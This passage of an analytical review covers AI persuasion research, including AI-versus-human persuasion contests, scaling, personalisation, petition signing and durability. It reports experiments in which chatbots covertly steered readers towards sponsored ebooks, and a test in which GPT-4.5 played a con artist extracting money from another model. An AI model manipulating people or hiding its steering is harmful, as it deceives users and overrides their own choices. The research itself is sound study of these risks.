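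Another reason throughput can't fully explain AI persuasiveness is that small models also write quickly. In the 2025 conversation experiments, a model with half a billion parameters had the same speed advantage over human typists as larger models, but shifted people's views by only 1.2 pp. Persuasion also depends on the content of the messages, which is better in larger and better-trained models.

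Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words persuade mainly because they add factual claims. Across the human and AI conditions in the contests, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, predicts 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the analysis controls for the number of claims, no significant difference remains between AI and humans. The correlation is strong, but it rests on averages for a small number of conditions, only four of them human, and the better-prepared humans probably differed from the others in more than the number of claims they made.

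The constrained AI's results fit this explanation least well. It made about 12 claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made fewer than 5. Going from 12 to 37 claims had come with a gain of 4.2 pp. If persuasion rose at that rate for every proportional increase in claims, the constrained AI should have been about 3.5 pp more persuasive than the debaters, but there was no difference. When the team included the constrained AI in its analysis, humans were an estimated 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, just short of significance (−0.1 to 3.0).

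The debaters may have been good at choosing the right fact or responding to what the other person had just written. The delay may also explain the result. The team changed length and speed together, so nobody knows how much of the 4.2 pp came from shorter messages and how much from the 92-second wait for each one. Testing an AI that answered at once in 50 words alongside one that wrote 300 words after the same wait would separate the two effects.

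The interface also slowed the humans down. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the team disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not start typing while they waited for a reply. A debater with 16 hours of research therefore had to type every fact from memory or notes, whereas a human campaigner who answers voters by text message can paste in a prepared paragraph. If the debaters could do the same, the AI's lead would probably shrink, although they would then be relying partly on text written in advance, much as the AI does.

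If the AI's lead comes mainly from throughput, it should shrink in a phone call. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, more than four times the debaters' typing speed, and a listener can't take in an AI's words much faster than a human's. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may be more or less persuasive by voice, on video or face to face, but point out that earlier experiments found only a small gain from political video over text and none from skilled, non-judgemental listening. Those experiments compared humans with humans, though, so they don't test what happens when the AI loses its speed advantage.

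If the AI's advantage comes from throughput, it may soon reach a limit in text chat, because people can read only so fast. Reading 294 words takes about a minute and a half, so the AI's replies already fill most of the time that participants are willing to spend. Further gains in a conversation of this length would have to come from better choices of what to say. The contests did not test this inference from the word counts.

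### Real money for charity

Participants give up nothing by stating an opinion on a scale, so in the fourth study the team measured donations instead. After a conversation with a median length of ten minutes, participants could keep a £1 bonus or donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6.

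Earlier experiments by the same group had found that a fact-heavy style changes opinions but works less well for getting people to act. So for this study, the team told the model to explain what a donation achieves, such as what a given sum pays for.

In the revised version of the paper, AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6. One point is a penny per participant on average, so AI brought in about 21p more per person and the canvassers under 7p more. In the June version, the effects were 17.2 points for AI and 6.4 for the canvassers, a gap of 10.8 (6.4 to 15.1). The ratio of AI's effect to the canvassers' rose from 2.7 to 3.2 with the revision, but the gap in pence is a safer figure because the canvassers' effect was barely distinguishable from zero in June. In the June version, AI persuaded 6 more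 people in every 100 to give something and also got larger sums from those who gave.

Participants also rated their partner on 14 statements about seven possible reasons for giving, such as emotion, a concrete plan to donate or the expectation of regret. The AI scored higher on all 14, including those about the six approaches it was not instructed to use. The team takes this as a sign that AI is better than the canvassers at a wide range of techniques. Another possible explanation is that people who had enjoyed a conversation, or had just given money after it, rated everything about it more highly.

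The donation result makes it harder to dismiss the effects on opinion as polite answers to a survey. But the money was a small windfall that participants had held for a few minutes, and giving away 20p of it is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly payment. Canvassers also usually raise money in person, where a smile or an awkward silence can help persuade people to give. The team did not test a constrained AI on donations, so it is unknown whether throughput explains the lead there as well.

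### Who and what the contests left out

The June version was titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. In the revision, the team added "in text-based dialogue" and replaced a claim about the most expert humans it could recruit with one about "the expert humans we tested". The narrower wording is better because competitive debaters learn to win over trained judges and may not be especially good at changing a stranger's mind in private. The canvassers were the most similar to salespeople and politicians, whom the team didn't test. They did no better than the selected laypeople at changing opinions, so real-world experience of persuasion didn't help much in this format.

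All the persuaders were strangers to their audience. A friend, a doctor or a local councillor has a reputation that no stranger can build in 14 minutes. The revised paper says that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. But reputation can also favour AI, on Burtell and Woodside's argument, because a human adviser risks losing that trust by pushing too hard and an AI may not.

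The contests also provide little evidence about scale, because all six models are commercial products of undisclosed size. According to Clark, the two Claude models did best, ahead of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Claude also came first on average in Chen and colleagues' experiments. This ranking by company may reflect post-training more than size. The models also differ in age, with GPT-4o about two years older than GPT-5.4. Every study used only the strongest systems available, so the contests include no small models that would show how persuasiveness changes with size.

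In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 pp among the uniformly tuned open models. Random laypeople and coached debaters are 5.0 pp apart, so a model improving at that rate would need about 2.7 orders of magnitude more compute, or roughly 500 times as much, to go from the laypeople's level to the debaters'. The AI's 4.1 pp lead over the coached debaters corresponds to about another 170-fold increase. These multiples could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because the contests and the 2025 experiments used different issues and models. Still, they show that human level is a wide band on the scaling curve, so two forecasters who both expect AI to level off "near human ability" could be thinking of models hundreds of times apart in compute.

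## Limits set by the measure, the audience and the topic

Larger models might stop scoring higher in persuasion experiments for any of three reasons. The test may have no room for a higher score (a measurement ceiling), the participants may be unwilling to change their views any further, whoever talks to them (an audience limit), or the models may have stopped getting better at persuasion (a persuader limit). All three produce the same flat line on a chart of persuasive effect against scale, and researchers need different data to identify each one.

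When a measurement ceiling causes a plateau, many participants finish at or near 100, and persuasiveness still rises among those who started low. In the best AI results so far, average final ratings are well below 100. For an audience that starts around 50, the 13.9 pp effect in the 2026 contests is a little over a quarter of the possible increase.

If the audience sets the limit, ratings level off below the top of the scale, and very different persuaders reach about the same effect with the same people. Evidence for such a limit is always provisional, because a later persuader may do better.

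If larger models stop improving at 10 pp but even one other persuader moves the same audience by 14 pp, the models had reached their own limit, not the audience's. Something similar happened in the 2026 contests, when AI moved people from the same pool much further than even the coached debaters did.

### Headroom and normalised gain

Headroom is the distance between a person's rating and the top of the scale. Someone who starts at 75 can rise by only 25 points, even if an argument removes every doubt, while someone who starts at 30 can rise by 70. Education researchers have the same problem with test scores, and often correct for it with the normalised gain:

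normalised gain = (after − before) / (100 − before).

Persuaders can rank differently by the share of the headroom they used than by raw gain, as in these two invented comparisons, A against B and C against D.

| Persuader | Average before | Average after | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 52 | 12 | 0.20 |
| B | 75 | 83 | 8 | 0.32 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 15 | 0.30 |
| D | 90 | 94 | 4 | 0.40 |

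A has the larger raw gain, but B was talking to people who mostly agreed already and still achieved a third of the gain that remained possible. The normalised gain is probably the fairer measure here.

Dividing the gain by the headroom is less fair to C, because a small error is a larger share of the headroom near the top of the scale. If control groups drift up by 2 points in both experiments, then without that drift D's gain is 2 points out of 10, or 0.20, and C's is 13 out of 50, or 0.26, so C is ahead on both measures.

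The formula works even less well for individuals. It is undefined for anyone who starts at 100, and a person who slips from 98 to 90 scores −4, which cancels out four people whom the persuader won over completely. Researchers can avoid these problems by applying the formula to group averages, but it still assumes that moving people from 75 to 80 is as hard as moving them from 50 to 60, and nobody has shown that opinions work that way. It makes sense to report both gains and to be suspicious of any ranking that depends on which one is used.

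In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 pp for participants at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp for those at the 75th. Headroom probably explains part of this difference, and they suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to move. If the two groups had started at 30 and 70 out of 100, each lead would be about 12% of the room left on the scale, and headroom could account for the whole difference. But people who already agreed may also have heard the best arguments before, which would be a limit in the audience. The final ratings could help distinguish the two explanations, because if headroom is the cause, many of the people who started high should have finished at 100.

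Counting people who change sides is another way to avoid the limit at the top of the scale. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the class of persuader. But in this count, a move from 49 to 51 counts as much as one from 5 to 95.

Most teams try to avoid the problem by choosing suitable issues. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) took their ten issues from an earlier experiment that had tested short messages on Democrats and Republicans. They chose issues on which messages had measurably changed opinions and the average opinion in each party was moderate. Checking each party separately matters because the overall average can hide extreme opinions. If one party averages 90 on a 100-point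 scale and the other 10, the overall average is 50, but half the audience can rise by only 10 points. A persuader who could otherwise raise everyone's score by 20 points would then show an average effect of only 15.

The experiment used issues on which messages had already worked, and these are likely to produce larger effects than a typical political issue. It is therefore a better guide to how persuasiveness changes with scale than to how persuasive AI is in politics generally.

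### OpenAI's percentile test

From September 2024 to February 2025, OpenAI used a persuasion test whose ceiling did not depend on how far opinions can move. The test drew on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators then read a post with one reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 evaluations.

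A model's score was the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model had a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI interpreted this as a percentile among human writers, so a model that scores 50 is level with them. The scores come from OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases.

| System card | Model | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 50.2 |
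| September 2024 | o1-mini | 69.5 |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 78.1 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 81.8 |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview, o1 | about 80 to 90 |
| January 2025 | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini | about 80 to 90 |
| February 2025 | Deep research and earlier models | about 80 to 90 |

The first four scores are from OpenAI's *o1 System Card*. Those for o1-mini and o1-preview are for the versions with safety measures in place; without them, they scored 68.4 and 75.7. The later ranges are from OpenAI's second *o1 System Card* (2024), its *o3-mini System Card* and its *Deep Research System Card*, which covers a system that browses the web and writes long reports.

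This looks like a plateau a little below the best humans, since OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above 95. But the score would flatten there even if the models kept improving, because it counts how often a model beats a human and ignores by how much. Suppose the quality of human and AI replies follows two bell curves of equal width. The score then depends on how many standard deviations the average AI reply is above the average human one:

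| AI's lead (standard deviations) | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 76 |
| 2 | 92 |
| 3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 99.8 |

The first standard deviation adds 26 points and the fourth adds 1.5. Any further improvement can add at most 0.2 points in total.

The grading scale lowers the ceiling further. The highest grade was a 5, so even a brilliant AI reply could only tie with a human reply that also got a 5. If 10% of the human replies got a 5, a model that got a 5 every time would beat the other 90% and score 90, or 95 if ties count as half a win. The cards do not include the distribution of grades, so the real ceiling is unknown, but OpenAI had chosen human replies that were already persuasive, and some of them probably got a 5.

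The scores are also hard to compare from one card to the next. OpenAI's o1-mini went from 69.5 in September to between 80 and 90 in December. OpenAI warned that results might differ slightly between the two cards because it had tested a newer GPT-4o and the final version of o1-preview. Neither change explains a jump of ten points or more for o1-mini. If the measure can shift that much between cards, it can't show whether models released a few months apart were equally persuasive.

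OpenAI ran a second test without human writers, so its scores had no ceiling at human level. People saw two short political posts by different models and picked the more persuasive one. In September, o1-preview beat GPT-4o 53.9% of the time. The full o1 beat GPT-4o 47.1% of the time in December, in a version without safety measures, and 53.3% in January. These models seem to have been about equally good at short posts, so the ceiling may not fully explain the flat percentile scores. But OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the results don't show the effect of scale.

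Deep research appears to be the last model with a ChangeMyView score. Its system card is dated 25 February 2025, and the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published two days later, left the test out. OpenAI said it was rethinking its approach because real-world persuasion also depends on personalisation, distribution at scale and repeated exposure. That April, it removed persuasion from its tracked risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it planned to rely instead on rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

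The GPT-4.5 system card still includes two simulated games in which a model has to manipulate GPT-4o. In one, the model plays a con artist trying to get a payment out of a target who has $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment most often, in 57% of conversations, but deep research took the most money, 21% of the total available, because GPT-4.5 asked for only two or three dollars. Which model is the better manipulator therefore depends on whether one counts payments or dollars. The target was also another AI, which may resist manipulation very differently from a person.

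### Topics and countries

Even when opinions have plenty of room to move, people are much harder to persuade on some topics than on others. In the 2024 message experiment, the effect averaged 5.77 pp and varied between issues with a standard deviation of 2.32 pp (95% interval 1.21 to 4.41). A typical model would have an effect of about 3.5 pp on an issue one standard deviation below the average and 8.1 pp on an issue one standard deviation above it. This 4.6 pp gap is about as large as the predicted gain from increasing a model's size from 7 billion to 300 billion parameters. A study that tests a small model on an easy issue and a large one on a hard issue could easily show no effect of scale.

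The benefit of scale also varies by issue. Hackenburg and colleagues left open whether larger models improve by the same proportion on every issue, but their estimates allow a rough check. If the gains were proportional, an issue with twice the average effect would also have twice the average slope. Effects and slopes would then be perfectly correlated, and their standard deviations would be the same percentage of their averages. The estimated correlation is 0.35, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.86, and the standard deviation is 40% of the average for effects and 69% for slopes. Strict proportionality therefore looks unlikely, but the intervals for the two percentages overlap, and ten issues are too few to say much more.

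In the 2026 contests, AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 pp) than among those who knew more (5.4 pp). This fits the idea that AI persuades by supplying information, because well-informed people have less to learn. Hackenburg and colleagues also split participants into 49 overlapping groups by demographics, politics and psychology. AI had a significant lead in 45 of them, and the lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 pp.

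The clearest differences between countries come from an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature* as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Chatbots argued with voters for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

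A lack of room to rise on the scale can't explain the small American effects, because people who plan to vote against a candidate start near the bottom and so had more room than most participants in policy experiments. The limit seems to come from the audience, since Americans had been hearing arguments about Trump for almost a decade and few were undecided. This would also fit the larger effect of the chatbot arguing for Harris, who had become the candidate only that summer, although the two chatbots may also have differed in how well they argued. The three elections differed in many ways, including how well voters knew the candidates, so the study can't identify which difference mattered.

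Smaller effects make gains from scale harder to detect. If a larger model is 50% more persuasive than a smaller one in every setting, it adds 5 points where the smaller model has an effect of 10, but only 2 where the smaller model has an effect of 4. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about six times as many participants as detecting a 5-point gain. Researchers who studied only American presidential candidates might well conclude that persuasiveness had levelled off, while others using the same models in Poland saw it rise.

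### Participants who want to please

Some participants may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. They have just read or heard an argument for a policy, so they can easily guess which answer the researchers would like. If they raise their ratings by a few points out of politeness, the experiment overstates how persuasive AI is.

Politeness could also distort the slope. Participants can guess the desired answer only if the argument is coherent enough to show which side it is on. Models too small to write a coherent message would gain nothing from politeness, and all larger models would gain about the same amount. Persuasion would then appear to rise steeply and flatten, which is roughly the pattern the 2024 team explained by task completion. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would account for only a few points.

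Results from the weakest models help to put an upper limit on the bias. In the 2025 conversation experiments, the smallest model shifted people's views by only 1.2 percentage points, so talking to a chatbot that argues for something doesn't add much by itself. The bias is even less of a concern in comparisons between AI and human persuaders, because the team didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. Any politeness towards a persuader should have raised both results, and if people are politer to a partner who seems human, the bias favoured the humans.

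A better check is whether opinions stay changed once participants no longer have a reason to be polite. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their three studies of opinion, and 2,782 rated their views again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9). The team argues that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or by participants telling researchers what they want to hear.

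That is a good argument for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared. People may have changed their minds and then drifted back, as they usually do after political messages, or some of the original change may never have been real. The follow-up can't distinguish between these explanations, and the team had not preregistered it.

AI's lead in donations is harder to explain as politeness, but it was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the conversation. When the team then gave the same people a new £1, those who had talked to the AI gave only 1.4p more than those who had talked to a fundraiser, and the true difference could have been zero (−2.2 to 5.0).

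Researchers could measure politeness bias by telling a random half of the participants which result they hope for. If those participants' ratings were no higher than the others', the bias would be a minor problem. If they were 3 points higher, researchers would have a rough estimate of how much people change their ratings to please them. Repeating the test with a weak and a strong model would also show whether the bias affects the slope of measured persuasiveness against scale.

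### Telling a plateau from a shallow slope

Even after ruling out other explanations, researchers must distinguish a flat line from a slowly rising one. An experiment can show that a slope is smaller than some value that matters, but not that it is exactly zero. If a team decides that gains below 0.5 pp per tenfold increase in scale are negligible, it can claim a plateau when the whole confidence interval is below 0.5 pp. The company-tuned models in the 2025 conversation experiments do not meet that standard, because their interval reached 1.85 pp.

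Small slopes take a great many participants to detect. Statisticians usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there, which requires the true difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Suppose a team compares two models, one ten times larger than the other, and the ratings have a scatter of 16.8 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions, as in the example in the first section. The number of participants needed for each model is then

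n = 2 × 16.8² × (2.8 / gain)².

| True gain from a tenfold increase | Participants per model |
|---|---|
| 3 pp | about 490 |
| 1.6 pp | about 1,700 |
| 1 pp | about 4,400 |
| 0.5 pp | about 17,700 |
| 0.3 pp | about 49,000 |

A study that could easily detect the slope in the 2024 message experiment would need more than thirty times as many people to detect a slope of 0.5 percentage points.

Models of the same size are not equally persuasive, so recruiting more people solves only part of the problem. In the 2024 experiment, the standard deviation between models was about 0.98 percentage points (interval 0.11 to 1.77), after allowing for size, chance and the particular messages. Two models would therefore typically differ by about a point even if size made no difference. A study of only two models can't show whether size or something else about them caused the gap, however many people take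 part.

Testing more models over a wider range of sizes would make the estimated slope more precise. If ten models are evenly spaced over two orders of magnitude and their persuasiveness varies by 0.98 pp for reasons other than size, the slope is uncertain by about 0.95 pp either way, even with unlimited participants. Narrowing that to 0.5 pp would take about 42 models over the same range, or about 9 over four orders of magnitude.

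A bend in the line is harder to detect than a slope. Researchers can look for one by comparing the slope among the smaller half of the models with the slope among the larger half. Each half has half as many models and covers half the range, and the difference combines the uncertainties of both slopes. With evenly spaced models, the difference is about four times as uncertain as the slope of the whole line. In the 2025 conversation experiments, the slope for the ten uniformly tuned models was uncertain by about 0.4 pp either way, so a difference between halves would be uncertain by about 1.7 pp. The results hinted at a bend from 3.1 to 1.4 pp per tenfold increase, a drop about as large as that uncertainty.

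These calculations are least favourable for the largest models, where a plateau matters most. A team that suspects persuasion stops rising at around a trillion parameters can't widen the range upwards, because much larger models don't exist yet. Over a single order of magnitude, measuring the slope to within 0.5 pp would take roughly 175 models of known size with the same post-training. Companies have released far fewer models of this size, and they post-train each one differently. A team could instead take a few large open models and make them as alike as possible in everything except size, which would reduce the 0.98 pp spread and so the number of models needed.

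## Personalised, repeated and agentic persuasion

Each scaling experiment tested a single encounter between a model and a stranger, and recorded the stranger's opinion immediately afterwards. Outside an experiment, a persuader may know a great deal about the person, come back every week, speak aloud, or try to get a signature or a sale rather than change an opinion. Even if persuasion levels off within a single chat, any of these differences could raise that limit. Researchers have tested some of these settings with thousands of people and others hardly at all.

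### Personal data

In the 2025 conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving a model data about the person it was talking to. The simplest was to add the participant's starting rating, and their written reasons for it, to the model's instructions. The team also trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other facts about the participant, such as age, gender, ideology and party. The most elaborate method gave all of this data to the reward model to help it choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

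Averaged over methods and experiments, personalisation added 0.43 pp (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp. No method added more than 1 pp in any experiment. At 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute, a developer could get the same average gain by training a model with about 1.7 times as much compute.

The debates that Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues staged between people and GPT-4 don't necessarily contradict this, although GPT-4 clearly beat its human opponents only when it had their personal data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports that GPT-4 with personal data had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without personal data. That figure combines the value of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had. If GPT-4 without the data had 1.2 times a human's odds (an invented figure), the data would have multiplied its odds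 by about 1.5, not 1.81. A significant advantage with the data and an insignificant one without the data can also be similar in size, so these results don't show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

The debates, with 900 participants, were also too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.43 pp, which would take about 24,000 people per group. If participants were split evenly between human and AI opponents, with and without personal data, each group had about 225 people. With a standard deviation of 16.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale, after adjusting for starting opinions, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two such groups extends about 3.1 pp either way. A gain would therefore have to be estimated at above 3 pp to be statistically significant, even if the true gain were much smaller. This is why small studies that report a benefit from personalisation will tend to overstate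 it.

The outcome measure may also have made the effect look larger. Odds reflect how often one persuader does better than another, so a persuader can score well by moving a few more people one step on a short scale, even if average opinion barely changes. Differences in the personal data given to the models explain less, because GPT-4 had background facts such as age and education, while the models in the larger study also had the participant's own reasons, which should be more useful for persuasion.

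Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose argument A moves half the audience by 10 points and the other half by 6, and argument B does the reverse. Using either argument on everyone moves the audience by 8 points on average, while giving each half the argument that suits it moves the audience by 10. If A is the better argument for everyone, matching adds nothing, however much the persuader knows about the audience. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small effect they found as a sign that people differ little in which arguments persuade them. A chatbot also learns about its audience during the conversation. Once someone types that a policy costs too much, an untailored model has most of the information that a tailored one was given beforehand.

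This may be why results vary with the topic. In four studies with 1,788 participants, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT tailored to the reader were more influential than generic ones on subjects such as exercise, the environment and giving to charity. People exercise for very different reasons, so appealing to the right one probably helps more than it would with a tax policy. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the same split, between studies in which tailoring to personality or values helped and large studies in which it added little to a strong generic prompt. The evidence is also thin, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

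A rating, a paragraph of reasons and nine facts are far less than an assistant could learn from years of someone's conversations. No experiment appears to have given a persuader that kind of history. The nearest work is *MERIT* (2026), which describes a memory system for persuasion over many sessions. The system records what happened in each session, which strategies worked, the person's apparent state of mind and the concessions they made in past negotiations. Its evaluation uses PERSIST, a dataset of interactions that span several years. A dataset can show whether a system recalls an old objection and writes a suitable reply, but not whether a person would change their mind. Burtell and Woodside argue that personal persuasion works best, and Barnes argues that a persuader should target the basis of a belief. Both arguments therefore remain untested in the setting where they are most plausible.

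### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether AI can get people to act, which is usually what a campaign wants. The experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a commercial model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, for instance to protect trees, change the voting system or oppose facial recognition. To sign, they had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and click a button, and the team counted only people who finished every step. The control group instead talked to an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, and then had the same chance to sign.

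The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition and were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch to another charity. They also clicked a screen slightly more often to raise money for it, but that effect was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

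Opinions moved much less, by 0.15 standard deviations for support of the petition in the second experiment. They changed mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Someone who rates a petition 6 out of 7 already largely agrees with it but may not have signed it.

The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The team found a correlation between the two effects of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These tests are weak on their own because they have so few points. The 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from about −0.60 to 0.79, so a moderate positive correlation could easily exist. Chance error in each estimated effect also pulls the correlations towards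 zero.

The results for information are better evidence that persuasion works differently on opinions and actions. In the first experiment, an instruction to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for randomly chosen instructions, but produced about the same number of signatures. In the second experiment, it was among the best of the eight instructions for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. How much participants felt they had learned strongly predicted the change in opinion (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but did not predict signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

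| Strategy in the second experiment | Extra signatures per 100 people |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Build up from small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies fell between the last two rows. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 4.5 points between the best and worst of eight equally good strategies, so the true range is probably narrower than the 7.5 points observed. Much of the effect may come from something all eight shared, such as several minutes thinking about a cause that the control group heard about only when asked to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that the difficulty of getting people to engage at all may limit AI's influence on behaviour more than the choice of technique does.

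That makes it risky to apply the scaling results to behaviour. Larger models change opinions more, apparently in large part because they supply more claims, but more claims did not lead to more signatures. No experiment has measured how the effect on action changes with model size. Both petition experiments instructed models to give facts about the issue, which allows a crude comparison over time. The instruction's effect on signing rose from about 12 to 16 points as newer models replaced some of the older ones. But two of the eight petitions had also changed, and a 4-point difference could be due to chance.

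The actions also required little of people. Someone who signs spends a minute, gives up some privacy and gets a few emails. The authors doubt that the results carry over to vaccination or diet. In the 2026 contests, where AI raised more in donations than professional canvassers, the sums were also small.

### Sponsored books

The largest effect of AI persuasion on a choice comes from shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent ebook readers browsed a real catalogue and picked a book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, and the chatbots differed in their instructions.

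| Condition | What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | A search page with sponsored books near the top, unlabelled | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | A chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | The same chatbot, told to steer people to sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
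| Labelled persuasion | The same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | The same, told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Moving sponsored books to the front of the chat made little difference, so the chat format alone did not persuade people. Instructing the model to steer people towards those books nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices compared with the search page. Labels and a warning lowered the share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Telling the model to hide its steering lowered the share by about 20 points, but it remained far higher than with placement alone, and fewer than one participant in ten could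 say which books the model had favoured.

An increase of almost 39 points is much larger than the 10 to 14 pp that models achieve on political opinions, probably because few people have a settled view about which of many unfamiliar ebooks they want, and they lose nothing by picking one over another. Participants could afterwards swap their book for $1, and only 30% to 39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the persuaded participants were as convinced of their choice as everyone else. The low rates also suggest that most participants, persuaded or not, valued their book at less than a dollar, so the shift might be much smaller for a car or a pension.

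After the researchers revealed the promotion, they let participants choose again between the book and cash. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, compared with 1.2 points for the search page. Most people who had kept a book after a chatbot steered them to it still chose it over the cash.

The five models, one of them an open model with 235 billion parameters, did not differ significantly in any condition. This is weak evidence about scale, because each model had only about 80 participants per condition, and a gap between two models would have to reach some 15 points to be significant. The experiments also had no human salespeople, so they can't be used to judge whether AI is above or below human level. They do show that the same kind of system can have an effect several times larger on a decision people care little about than on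 political opinions, so a ceiling measured on political opinions does not apply to persuasion in general.

### How long the effects last

A later conversation can build on an earlier one only to the extent that the first effect lasts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month after the conversation. In the 2026 contests, AI's effect fell from 12.9 pp immediately after the conversation to 1.9 pp after 5 to 10 months, about 15% of its original size.

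These figures don't fit a steady rate of forgetting. If 40% of an effect survived each month, about 1% would remain after five months and about 0.01% after ten. Even the bottom of the interval for the 2026 follow-up, 0.4 pp, is 3% of the original effect. More likely, most of the effect fades quickly and the rest fades slowly. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different models and issues.

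AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect over time as human persuaders did. There was some reason to expect AI's effects to fade faster, because long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions adopted without much scrutiny tend not to last. In the 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was still 1.5 pp ahead of the humans (0.5 to 2.4), down from 5.6 pp among the same people.

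Changes in moral judgements may last better, at least for a couple of weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects still present 14 to 16 days after the conversation, but only 47 people took part in that follow-up, and their average age was under 23.

### What repeated conversations could add

A simple model shows how much repetition might matter. Suppose each conversation adds d percentage points, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next conversation. The effect just after each conversation is then

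d, then d + rd, then d + rd + r²d, and so on,

which approaches d / (1 − r).

With d = 10 pp and r = 0.4, roughly the share left after a month, monthly conversations give effects of 10, 14, 15.6 and 16.2 pp. Most of the gain from repetition comes with the second conversation. The effect eventually settles at 16.7 pp after each conversation and falls to 6.7 pp just before the next, so the effect on someone who votes on a random day is between those two figures.

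People forget less between conversations when the conversations are more frequent. The middle column of the table assumes that opinions fade at a steady rate within each month. Under that assumption, the formula gives a shift of 332 points on a 100-point scale for daily contact, which is impossible, so d can't stay constant. The last column uses a more realistic rule, in which a person starts at 50 and each conversation closes a fifth of the distance left to 100. The first conversation adds 10 pp, later ones add less, and the total settles at 10 / (1 − 0.8r).

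| Time between conversations | Share surviving (r) | Total with a constant gain | Total with a shrinking gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten months | 0.15 | 11.8 pp | 11.4 pp |
| One month | 0.40 | 16.7 pp | 14.7 pp |
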